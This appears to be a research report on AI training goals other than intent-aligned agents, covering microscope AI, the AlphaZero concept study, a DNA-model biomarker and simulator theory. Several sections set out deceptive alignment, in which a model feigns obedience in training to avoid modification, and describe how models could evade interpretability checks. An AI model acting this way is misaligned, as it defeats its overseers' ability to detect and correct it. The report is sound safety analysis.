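# Safe training goals that are not intent-aligned agents

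## Training goals, intent alignment and the tests for a target

To build a modern AI model, developers choose an architecture, data and a numerical measure of performance. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on that measure. The developers do not design the workings of the resulting program and often cannot understand them. Much of AI safety research concerns what sort of program training will produce.

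Most proposals aim to produce an agent, meaning a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world, and seek safety by getting that agent to work for its operators. A smaller group of proposals seeks safety in other ways, with targets that include a model that researchers study but never deploy, a system that only predicts text or events, an agent that learns one step at a time, and a specialist with no competence outside one domain. The safety of these systems would not come from having the right goals, so the usual way of judging a proposal, which starts from the system's goals, needs some changes before it applies to them.

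### What intent alignment covers

In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, called the common aim intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and misaligned otherwise. His standard bad case is a system that pursues a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If the system is much more competent than people are, the compromise may be mostly paperclips. He compared the danger to a society with ten bad employees for every human, and guessed that alignment failures make the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation.

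The definition concerns motive, not competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because he was trying to get what she wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Similarly, an aligned AI could misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned successor by mistake.

Christiano grants that "trying" is imprecise when applied to a machine. He rejects inferring a system's motive from the objective that shaped it, because evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, yet few people make that their aim. Critics add that if an AI infers its operator's wishes from a badly wrong theory of human behaviour, it is not obvious whether the AI is mistaken about those wishes or pursuing something else.

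The definition is harder to apply to a system that is not trying to do anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its makers optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it conducts no search and so has no goal. They argue that ordinary image classifiers generally have a purpose but no goal either.

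One could still attribute to the bottle cap the objective "1 if it does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". Every object perfectly satisfies an objective of that kind, so knowing it doesn't help predict anything.

Taken literally, Christiano's definition makes the bottle cap misaligned, since it is not trying to do what anyone wants. The paperclip maximiser is misaligned under the same definition, but the danger he describes comes from competent systems working at cross purposes to people, and a bottle cap has no purposes. The definition works well for classifying agents, but calling a proposed system with no aims misaligned does not indicate whether it is safe.

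A system can have no aims and still be unsafe to use. Suppose a predictor with no aims accurately forecasts what a set of cameras will show, and an operator always picks the action whose forecast shows the happiest people. The operator may choose a world in which people look happy on camera but are not. The harm would come from how the operator used the predictor.

### Outer and inner alignment

Before 2021, researchers commonly judged proposals by asking whether the training objective was a good one and whether the trained model would pursue it. A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues named these outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the trained model's own objective, and it arises only when the trained model is itself an optimiser. The paper calls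 such a model a mesa-optimiser, though "inner optimiser" is plainer.

The inner match can fail, for example, in an agent trained to navigate mazes. The agent learns by reinforcement, so training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, which here is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent whose objective is "reach a door" and an agent whose objective is "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, and training does not favour either objective. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent will still navigate competently, but to a red object instead of a door.

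*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds two questions about competitiveness to those about outer and inner alignment, and evaluates eleven proposals on all four. This checklist works well for proposals that aim at an agent with a good objective, but badly for two of the others: microscope AI, in which people train a predictor and study it without deploying it as an agent, and STEM AI, a system restricted to science, engineering and mathematics.

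Hubinger tests outer alignment by asking whether we would like a model that was trying to do as well as possible on the training objective. For microscope AI, he answers that we probably would not, because of a theoretical argument that perfect prediction, in the limit, may involve deceptive optimisation. He adds that this does not rule the proposal out, because the plan is to detect optimisation of any kind and halt training if it appears. For inner alignment, he notes that the question becomes "rather different", since the developers hope for a model with no objective to align. He judges STEM AI similarly, as probably not outer-aligned but possibly safe anyway. Failing the outer-alignment test therefore leaves open whether a proposal is safe, so the test is measuring the wrong thing.

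Hubinger later came to a similar view of the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". In a footnote to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) concede that the original definitions "don't really apply" to predictive models. They still use the terms in a looser sense. "Outer" problems are those that remain even if the model is the kind of predictor they want, and "inner" problems are those in getting that kind of predictor at all.

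### Training stories

The replacement came from Hubinger's 2021 essay *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He proposed that anyone who trains a potentially dangerous model should first write down a training story, which has two parts. The training goal describes the model that developers hope to get, how it would work inside, and why it would be good to have. The training rationale gives the reasons for believing that training will produce that model. The 2023 paper restates both parts, but the finer detail below, including the cat example and the list of goal types, comes second-hand from readers' notes on the essay.

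Suppose a team trains a network to pick out photographs of cats, and its stated goal is "a model that classifies cats well". That goal describes only behaviour, and very different programs could behave that way. One might run each image through a set of visual heuristics much like those of human sight. Another might be an agent that values correct cat classification for its own sake and labels photographs accurately as a means to it. Nobody could tell the two apart on the test photographs. But given wider powers, the agent, unlike the first program, might have reason to interfere with the world, for instance to secure a supply of easier photographs.

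"A model that classifies cats with the heuristics of human vision" is a better goal because it excludes the agent. It also supports an argument for safety, since visual heuristics involve no search over actions and so would not find an extreme one. The description can also be shown false, and later evidence indicated that it partly was, because the usual image classifiers diverge from human heuristics. A team that had relied on it would know which step of its argument had failed, but would have learned nothing from "classifies cats well", which would have remained true throughout.

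Language models present the same problem on a larger scale. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things that a model that predicts text very well might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. The long-run agent might accept a poor prediction now to make later text easier to predict, which a plain predictor would never do. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers who know only that they trained a model on prediction cannot safely use it for anything, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

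How much detail a training goal needs is a matter of judgement. Hubinger wants a description that suits the training process, corresponds to features researchers know how to look for, and breaks into parts they can check one at a time. He does not ask for enough detail to program the model by hand, which developers can almost never provide.

The rationale has to cover constraints and nudges. Constraints are conditions that any trained model will meet, such as fitting the data and running on the chosen architecture. Many models meet them, so the developer also needs nudges, which are reasons why training should produce the intended model rather than another one. A typical nudge is an appeal to simplicity, on the theory that training tends to find simpler programs first.

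Some plans specify no such mechanism. OpenAI once proposed training a language model to assist with alignment research, and described what the assistant would do but almost nothing about how it would work internally. By Hubinger's standard, that is barely a training goal. A defender could reply that people might reasonably trust a weak assistant on its record, then use it to work out the mechanism of a stronger one. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how smoothly the problem grows with capability, and the framework does not settle it.

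The essay also surveys the kinds of model one might aim for. Four of its seven types are not intent-aligned agents.

| Goal type | What the model would be | Intent-aligned agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimising model | An optimiser of the exact score used in training | Only if the score captures what the operator wants |
| Fully aligned agent | An agent that cares about everything humans care about | Yes, and more than that |
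| Corrigible agent | An agent that lets people correct it or switch it off, or helps them decide when to | Close to it |
| Myopic agent | An agent that optimises only within tight limits, such as the immediate effect of its next action | No |
| Simulator | A system that does nothing except simulate something else, such as a physical process or an internet user | No |
| Narrow agent | An agent with great skill in one domain and little or no thought about others | No |
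| Truthful question-answerer | A system that reports, in terms people understand, what its model of the world implies | No |

Simulators and truthful question-answerers are not intent-aligned agents because they are not agents. Myopic and narrow agents do choose outputs for their effects, but the case for their safety rests on how little they pursue or know about. If that case is correct, a narrow agent could be indifferent to its operator's wishes and still be harmless.

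### Three questions for every target

Hubinger asks four questions about a training story, two about the goal and two about the rationale. His labels are long ("training rationale competitiveness" is one), so this report uses shorter ones. It also combines the two questions about competitiveness, which leaves three tests called desirability, competitiveness and achievability.

A training goal is desirable if every model that fits it would be safe and useful. The goal "a system that predicts text accurately" fails this test if even one program that predicts text accurately would be dangerous. The developer must then either tighten the description or stop claiming that the goal is desirable. The harm in the camera example is also a failure of desirability, because the predictor fits its description perfectly and the harm comes from how it is used.

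Competitiveness matters because safety alone is easy to achieve. Hubinger remarks that doing nothing is perfectly safe but unacceptable, since it leaves everyone else's systems as dangerous as before. Performance competitiveness is whether a model that met the goal could do the work people would otherwise use other AI systems for. Implementation competitiveness is whether the training process is practical for developers compared with ordinary training, given the computing power, data and effort it needs. A target can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, training a text predictor is standard industrial practice, but a predictor that may only imitate humans cannot safely exceed what some group of humans could do. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal.

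Achievability is whether the training process would produce a model that fits the goal. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of this, as the maze and cat classifier examples show, and in one case it would be no evidence at all.

### Deceptive alignment

An inner optimiser with the wrong objective would normally score badly at some point in training, and the algorithm would then change it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described how it might avoid this. If the model understands that poor scores lead to modification, and has an objective that modification would erase, its best course is to score well. They called this deceptive alignment and presented it as a hypothesis.

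Their example is a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many rounds as it can. There are five rounds, and the first two are for training. If the robot makes a wrong move in either one, an update after that round replaces its objective with the training objective. There are no updates in the last three rounds.

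If the robot knows all this, it can compare two plans. If it goes to B in the first round, the update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it can go to B in the next three. The second plan looks exactly like obedience during training, and it is better by the robot's own measure because the robot reaches B more often.

The authors give three conditions that must all hold. The model's objective has to extend across parameter updates, or the model would have no reason to care what an update did to it and would pursue B immediately. The model has to know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly which one. And it has to expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it would have nothing to wait for. Several of the targets in the table are meant to break the first condition, since an agent that gives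 no weight to anything after its next action gains nothing by waiting.

When the training goal is a pure predictor, the corresponding failure is a deceptive agent that predicts well in order to survive training. Hubinger and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that this is less likely for predictors than for most targets. The usual case for expecting deception assumes a complicated intended goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is very complicated, so training might more easily produce a model that has some simple long-term goal and works out at run time what its overseers want to see. "Predict the next piece of text" is a simple goal. Nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive model would also have to do, so it would be little or no simpler than an honest predictor.

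The same paper also gives reasons for doubt. A predictor must hold some fixed idea of which stream of data it is predicting, which adds complexity that a deceptive agent might avoid. Predicting people, who plan ahead, requires machinery for long-term planning, and further training could lead the model to use that machinery for its own ends. The paper treats this as especially plausible once developers add reinforcement learning. It still calls prediction the easiest inner-alignment problem its authors know of, but its argument is theoretical and concerns which programs training finds simplest. It looks to tools for reading a model's internals to resolve what that argument leaves uncertain.

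## Microscope AI: studying a predictor instead of deploying it

In microscope AI, developers train a large predictive model but never let it act. They study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and people then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Most safety proposals instead use tools for reading a network's internals to check a system that will later do the work itself.

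The idea comes from Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied what neural networks learn, and from researchers around him. One of them, Nick Cammarata, coined the name. Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and a year later made it one of his eleven proposals. Olah explains it with Google Translate. To translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about both languages, but ordinary users see only the translations. A microscope would be an interface to that linguistic knowledge, and its users might never ask for a translation.

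Olah also thinks that understanding a model requires understanding the data it works on. If so, studying a good model is a way to learn about its data, much as looking through a telescope is a way to learn about stars.

### What developers would be aiming for

Hubinger breaks the proposal into two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand. During training, they use interpretability tools to check that the model is only predicting, and they stop if they find it optimising. Once a model passes, they use the same tools to work out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge when making decisions.

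The training goal is therefore a pure predictor that works with concepts people can understand. The argument for this goal is that such a model has no objective to pursue, and would have little means of pursuing one if it did, because nobody acts on its outputs. Reading the model's internals could also help with the camera predictor described earlier, whose operator chose whichever action made people look happiest on screen. A model that forecasts the screen accurately may well also represent what is happening off screen. An operator who could read that part of the model might see that the people were only pretending to be happy.

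The description is unclear because modelling and optimising overlap. A model of the economy that correctly answers "What is the best thing for this firm to do next?" has to find the best action, which is optimisation. Hubinger mentions three possible solutions: rule out such questions, make sure the model estimates the answers without optimising, or find some other way to make them safe. He considers it an open question whether anyone can sensibly separate modelling from optimising. How much this matters depends on the data. A model of DNA sequences would rarely have to work out anyone's best move, whereas a model of firms, governments or chess players would have to do so constantly.

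The safety argument also doesn't cover the people or systems that act on the knowledge. Under the 2019 post's proposal, people could apply what they learn "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". An automated system that acted on this knowledge would be an agent, and its developers would need a separate argument for its safety.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

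The second step works only if people can learn something new from a network's internals. The closest experiment used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar human concepts represented in AlphaZero's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025, first version 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players.

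They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. From any given position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play. The researchers took the line that came out best and compared it with worse lines from the same search. If AlphaZero favours the best line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the best line than along the others. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's internal activity t moves into the best line, and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same point in a worse line. The method then looks for a vector v that solves this problem:

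minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A working version also has to exclude the all-zero vector, which satisfies every condition. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers added further conditions from worse lines that branch off a move or more later, which made v less likely to capture only noise.

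They searched two layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied internal activity than grandmasters' games did. In one of those layers, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The board positions themselves were about equally varied (728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for grandmasters' games), so the extra variety arose inside the network.

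The search produced many vectors, some of which stood for concepts people already knew, while others applied to only one position. To favour advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other.

They then tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. They used an older version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Networks trained on a concept's positions learned much faster than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved a network as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play would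 have. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions of internal activity for each set. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept vector from the grandmasters' directions and, separately, from the same number of AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, although some grandmaster may still have thought of it.

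The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words. Each player got a different set of concepts because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible in the players' limited time.

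In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, though the detour seems to achieve very little. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

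| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, it should be at least about 0.3. The average gain could still be more than twice that, so the result may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

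A larger problem is that the study describes no control group. The four grandmasters might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, because they could have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are hard to prime because they already look for unobvious ideas. Their test on neural networks did include such a comparison, and networks taught a concept also got better at random positions, so some of the benefit was general. The study also scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's, and it did not measure whether anyone played better chess afterwards. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right.

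The experiment also doesn't test microscope AI's safety argument. AlphaZero searches for winning moves, so it would fail the check for optimisation, and the method for finding concepts depends on that search. The lessons consisted of AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers used the network's internals to choose which ones to show.

### A biomarker from a model of DNA

Biology has cases that fit the proposal better, because the models there only predict. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of Pleiades. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained this 7-billion-parameter model on human DNA, including data on methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA that affects which genes are active. Pleiades learned mainly by predicting the next item in a sequence. *Human whole epigenome modelling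 for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reported that a classifier built on the model could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in blood.

To find out how, Goodfire's researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes easily recovered both a fragment's methylation and its length. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model relies on it, so the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced the diagnosis back through these features and found that nine of them accounted for most of the diagnostic classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

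Earlier research had tied Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, and the team had expected methylation to dominate. Researchers were already studying fragment length for cancer detection, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's, so the connection was new. An investigator could in principle have tested it without a model, but would first have had to pick it out from a vast number of candidates.

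The team next checked whether the finding held without Pleiades. They measured fragment length in seven ways in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. Eleven of these stayed useful when the team repeatedly resampled the data, and they used those eleven in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that anyone can inspect. They trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

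Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5. Fragment length alone scored 0.78 in the separate group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A model using only methylation scored 0.55, one using only estimates of which cells the fragments came from scored 0.54, and one using all three scored 0.84. On patients with Parkinson's disease the final classifier did no better than guessing, which suggests that the signal isn't just a general sign of neurodegeneration.

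With 25 people in the test, these numbers are very uncertain. The interval for methylation alone, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps heavily with the interval for length, so the data do not firmly establish which signal is better. Goodfire also warns that length might track some quirk of how the samples were collected instead of the disease. The second group was independent, but the same team ran the test and says that validation in larger groups is still under way. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but for now it is a promising hypothesis that has passed one small test.

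Even so, the case shows an advantage of microscope AI that the chess study lacks. The finding consists of eleven measurable quantities, which other laboratories can check without trusting Pleiades or even having access to it.

### What the tools miss

Both studies recovered only a small part of what their models had learned. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a straight-line direction in the network's activity, and only for one concept per plan. They also could not fully explain what their concepts meant. They mapped one concept's links to familiar ones and found connections to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links did not define the concept.

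Olah expected something like this. He thinks that models become harder to interpret as they grow past the simplest kinds, because they lack the capacity for accurate concepts and use confused ones instead. He thinks they become easier to interpret again as they get stronger, and he found newer image classifiers easier to interpret than older ones. He predicts that beyond roughly human level, their concepts will remain crisp but become alien. AlphaZero's concepts seem to have reached that stage. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can sometimes learn an alien concept from examples even when nobody can name it, though these grandmasters were some of the best chess players in the world.

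Olah is more optimistic than most about how far this can go. He compares interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but he thinks it would be faithful to the network and understandable to people.

Sparse autoencoders were a leading attempt to make progress towards that. They address superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap and a single unit rarely represents just one. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method as "partially" separating the concepts.

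In a 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical downstream tasks and said it would give research on them lower priority. Peng and colleagues cite that update in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), along with work in which even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. They argue that the method is better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

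If they are right, the tools are better for extracting new knowledge from a model than for checking it for optimisation. A scientist looking for new knowledge can miss most of what a model contains and still benefit, because each finding is useful and she can test it separately, as Goodfire's team did. A developer checking for optimisation knows what he is looking for and has to find it every time, because missing it once could defeat the purpose of the check. The disappointing results concern work more like the developer's, and the proposal's safety depends on that work.

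Some limits come from the model rather than the tool used to study it. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of two models trained on single-cell gene activity and catalogued more than 107,000 features. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in data, missed 99.8 per cent of them. The features contained plenty of organised biology but minimal regulatory logic.

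He also tested whether the models had learned which genes control which others, or only which genes tend to be active together, and found very little sign that they had learned control. When he repeated the test with data from several tissues, only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, passed, a marginal improvement. He concluded that the bottleneck was the models' representations. Better tools for inspecting the models would not help if the models had not learned which genes control which others.

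### Whether understanding can replace agents

Kendiukhov's result is relevant to a common objection to microscope AI, that a store of facts may be a poor guide to action. Someone developing a drug wants to know what will happen if she switches a gene off, and she can't learn that just from knowing which genes are usually active together. Training a model only to predict passive observations may not teach it to separate causes from correlations if the correlations predict just as well. Planning over many steps is harder still, because each action changes the situation for the next.

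The chess study arguably extracted this sort of knowledge, since its concepts concern plans that run for many moves and the players applied them to new positions. But AlphaZero acquired those concepts by choosing moves and learning from the results. The study gives no reason to expect that a model trained only to predict games would learn equally good plans. A developer who wanted such plans might have to train an agent and study it without releasing it, which would lose the proposal's assurance that the model is not optimising.

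Developers already know how to train large predictors at a competitive price, so microscope AI's implementation competitiveness depends mainly on how much work it takes to interpret them. This is hard to estimate while interpretability tools are incomplete.

Hubinger considers performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the proposal. Microscope AI cannot control a robot's hand, and it is unsuitable for large volumes of small decisions, where paying a person to make each one would cost too much. He thinks it could do well where a few decisions matter a great deal, as in running a company or directing AI research, because a person's time costs little relative to the stakes and others may prefer to negotiate with a human. People could also use what they learn to build other systems safely. Goodfire's logistic regression is a small example of a separate tool developed by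 studying a model.

The chess results suggest that people fail to learn much of what a model knows by studying it. After studying AlphaZero's own solutions, some of the world's strongest players still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Someone who only wanted the best move would have done far better to use AlphaZero directly. The results may overstate the gap, because the players had limited time and could not query AlphaZero about moves it had rejected. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing such queries in future work.

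Olah generally agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents. He ranks them last among the ways he thinks interpretability could help with safety, behind catching faults before deployment, designing networks deliberately and giving feedback about how a model reaches its answers. He has not given up on microscopes entirely, because the field might come to value understanding over benchmark scores. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that if the leading group of developers had very good tools and a long lead over its rivals, it might get by with microscopes long enough to learn how to align agents. That would take unusual restraint from a group that could build something more powerful.

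### Inner optimisers and training against the tools

Training might not produce a pure predictor. The main worry, as with any predictor, is that a model that learns to predict planners could become an inner optimiser itself. The risk is probably lowest for models of DNA or cells, where the data contain no planners, and highest for models trained on human text. But human text is also where one would look for the strategic knowledge that makes microscope AI attractive as a replacement for agents.

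The plan relies on interpretability tools to catch any optimiser that does appear. Olah compares this check to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot, because developers who don't like what they find can throw the model away and train another. To measure progress, his team used an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Reliable success would be good evidence that the tools can find faults that someone else has hidden, but weaker evidence that they can find faults a model hides itself, since the altered network isn't trying to conceal anything.

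Hubinger considers the second kind of model when discussing a related proposal that combines agents with transparency checks. He expects a check at the end of training to catch ordinary faults but probably not a deceptive model, because it could be very hard to build tools that withstand a model trying to trick them. He suggests running the checks during training, so that deception never develops. Microscope AI does this in a mild form by halting training as soon as the tools detect optimisation. It would still fail if a model began to optimise and learned to hide it before the tools detected it.

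A stronger version would make the tools' results part of the training score, so the model would lose points whenever its internals looked wrong. This could steer training away from models that nobody can understand. But when Olah and his co-authors proposed the idea, they warned that "this may lead to the model fooling us".

A model can learn to evade the tools without any cunning. Suppose a tool raises an alarm when it detects a certain pattern of internal search, and training penalises the alarm. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer searching, or by searching in a way the tool does not detect. If searching helps the model predict, undetected search gives the better total score. The less the tools cover, the more ways a model has to search undetected, and once it does, the tools will show no problem.

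Halting training creates less pressure to evade the tools than penalising the model does. A penalty can push the model towards evasion at every update, and a training run may contain millions, whereas a developer who discards a few bad models makes only a few selections. But the difference is only one of degree, because a developer who restarts training until a model passes will eventually get one that either contains no optimiser or contains one the tool missed. A developer could keep some tools out of training and use them only for a final check, but this works only if the check isn't repeated until a model passes. Hubinger and Olah present the worry about fooling the tools as an argument, not an experimental finding, so how quickly models would learn to evade any particular tool is an empirical question.

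If researchers' tools missed an optimiser inside the model, not deploying the model would still limit the harm. The optimiser could influence events mainly through what researchers read in the model's internals and believed. That risk is small for a claim about fragment length and Alzheimer's, because researchers can test the claim in new patients. Strategic advice for a company or a government is much harder to test before anyone acts on it, so the people reading the model would have to rely on the same tools that had missed the optimiser.

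## Language models as simulators of text and its authors

Microscope AI never uses a predictor's outputs. For a model of human text, this means giving up a lot, including essays, programs and arguments that anyone can read without special tools. Developers could instead use the predictor's outputs and be careful about what they ask it to write. Whether that can be safe depends on what kind of system the predictor is.

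Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 90 per cent gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 1 per cent gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over a vast amount of existing text. Developers call this stage pre-training and the resulting model a base model. To generate text, a short program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

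### One model, many characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the writer known as janus, gave an influential account of base models by comparing them to the laws of physics. Depending on the starting point, the laws of physics can produce a falling rock or a person with plans, but the laws do not share the person's plans. On this view, a base model is like the laws, and the prompt is like the starting point. The characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, may have goals, but the model that generates them does not.

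The prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a single model can write both sides of an argument. If a story is heading towards the villain's downfall, the model will write the careless mistake that ruins him. A model that had taken on the villain's goals would have no reason to write that mistake.

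janus rejects the idea that a single agent stands behind all the characters and wants only to predict well, because such an agent should write text that is easy to continue, try to improve itself and resist being shut down, and pre-training encourages none of these behaviours. A base model generates no passages during pre-training. The algorithm compares the model's probabilities with text that people have already written, so no output can make the next prediction easier. This removes one reason to expect an agent, though it doesn't establish what is inside the network.

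The argument also depends on the text staying independent of the model. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how this can fail. Suppose a model produces a memorable explanation of a formula, and people repeat it in papers and blogs that become training data for the next model. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, it will predict that data better. Over several generations, training could favour computations that make the world's text resemble their own output, even though each model is trained only to predict text. This pressure is not zero, but it is much weaker than a direct reward for changing the world.

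janus also distinguishes a simulator from an oracle, a system that tries to give true answers. Pre-training rewards realism, so where a human author would probably have been wrong, the best prediction is the error. (One later proposal, Scientist AI, tries to avoid this by separating claims from facts in the training data.)

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the simulator view with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits those answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so no object had been fixed beforehand.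 Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way. The model starts with a range of possible characters, and each line of dialogue narrows the range. They add that a model could easily commit to an object by writing it down in notes hidden from the user.

Regenerating answers also helps to distinguish between kinds of false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say nearly every time that France are the champions, because a well-informed person would have said so in 2018. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may give any one buyer consistent answers, but it will lie about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the car's age and about the age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, so someone who plays both buyers can catch the lies.

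Shanahan and colleagues conclude that with a chat model built on a base model, "it is role-play all the way down". They find this only somewhat reassuring, because a character with access to email or a bank account can do real damage, and films and novels have given models many examples of an AI that turns on people to save itself. Since some of a simulator's characters are dangerous, being a simulator is not enough to make a model desirable. The developer also has to control which character appears.

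### Describing a world in which the right text is likely

Hubinger and colleagues propose to do this by conditioning, which means giving the model evidence about a situation and letting it predict what text would follow. Their picture differs slightly from janus's, because they think a strong model has to predict the surrounding world as well as the author, since what people write depends on what is happening around them. They compare the whole process that turns events into training data to a camera. A prompt is evidence that the camera has recorded certain words. The model infers what sort of world would have produced those words and predicts what else the camera would record there.

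A good prompt describes a situation in which the text one wants is also the likely text. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. That was a sensible prediction, because most documents with that title would not contain a full solution. They then presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model wrote an introduction that claimed to offer a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of how such a report would sound.

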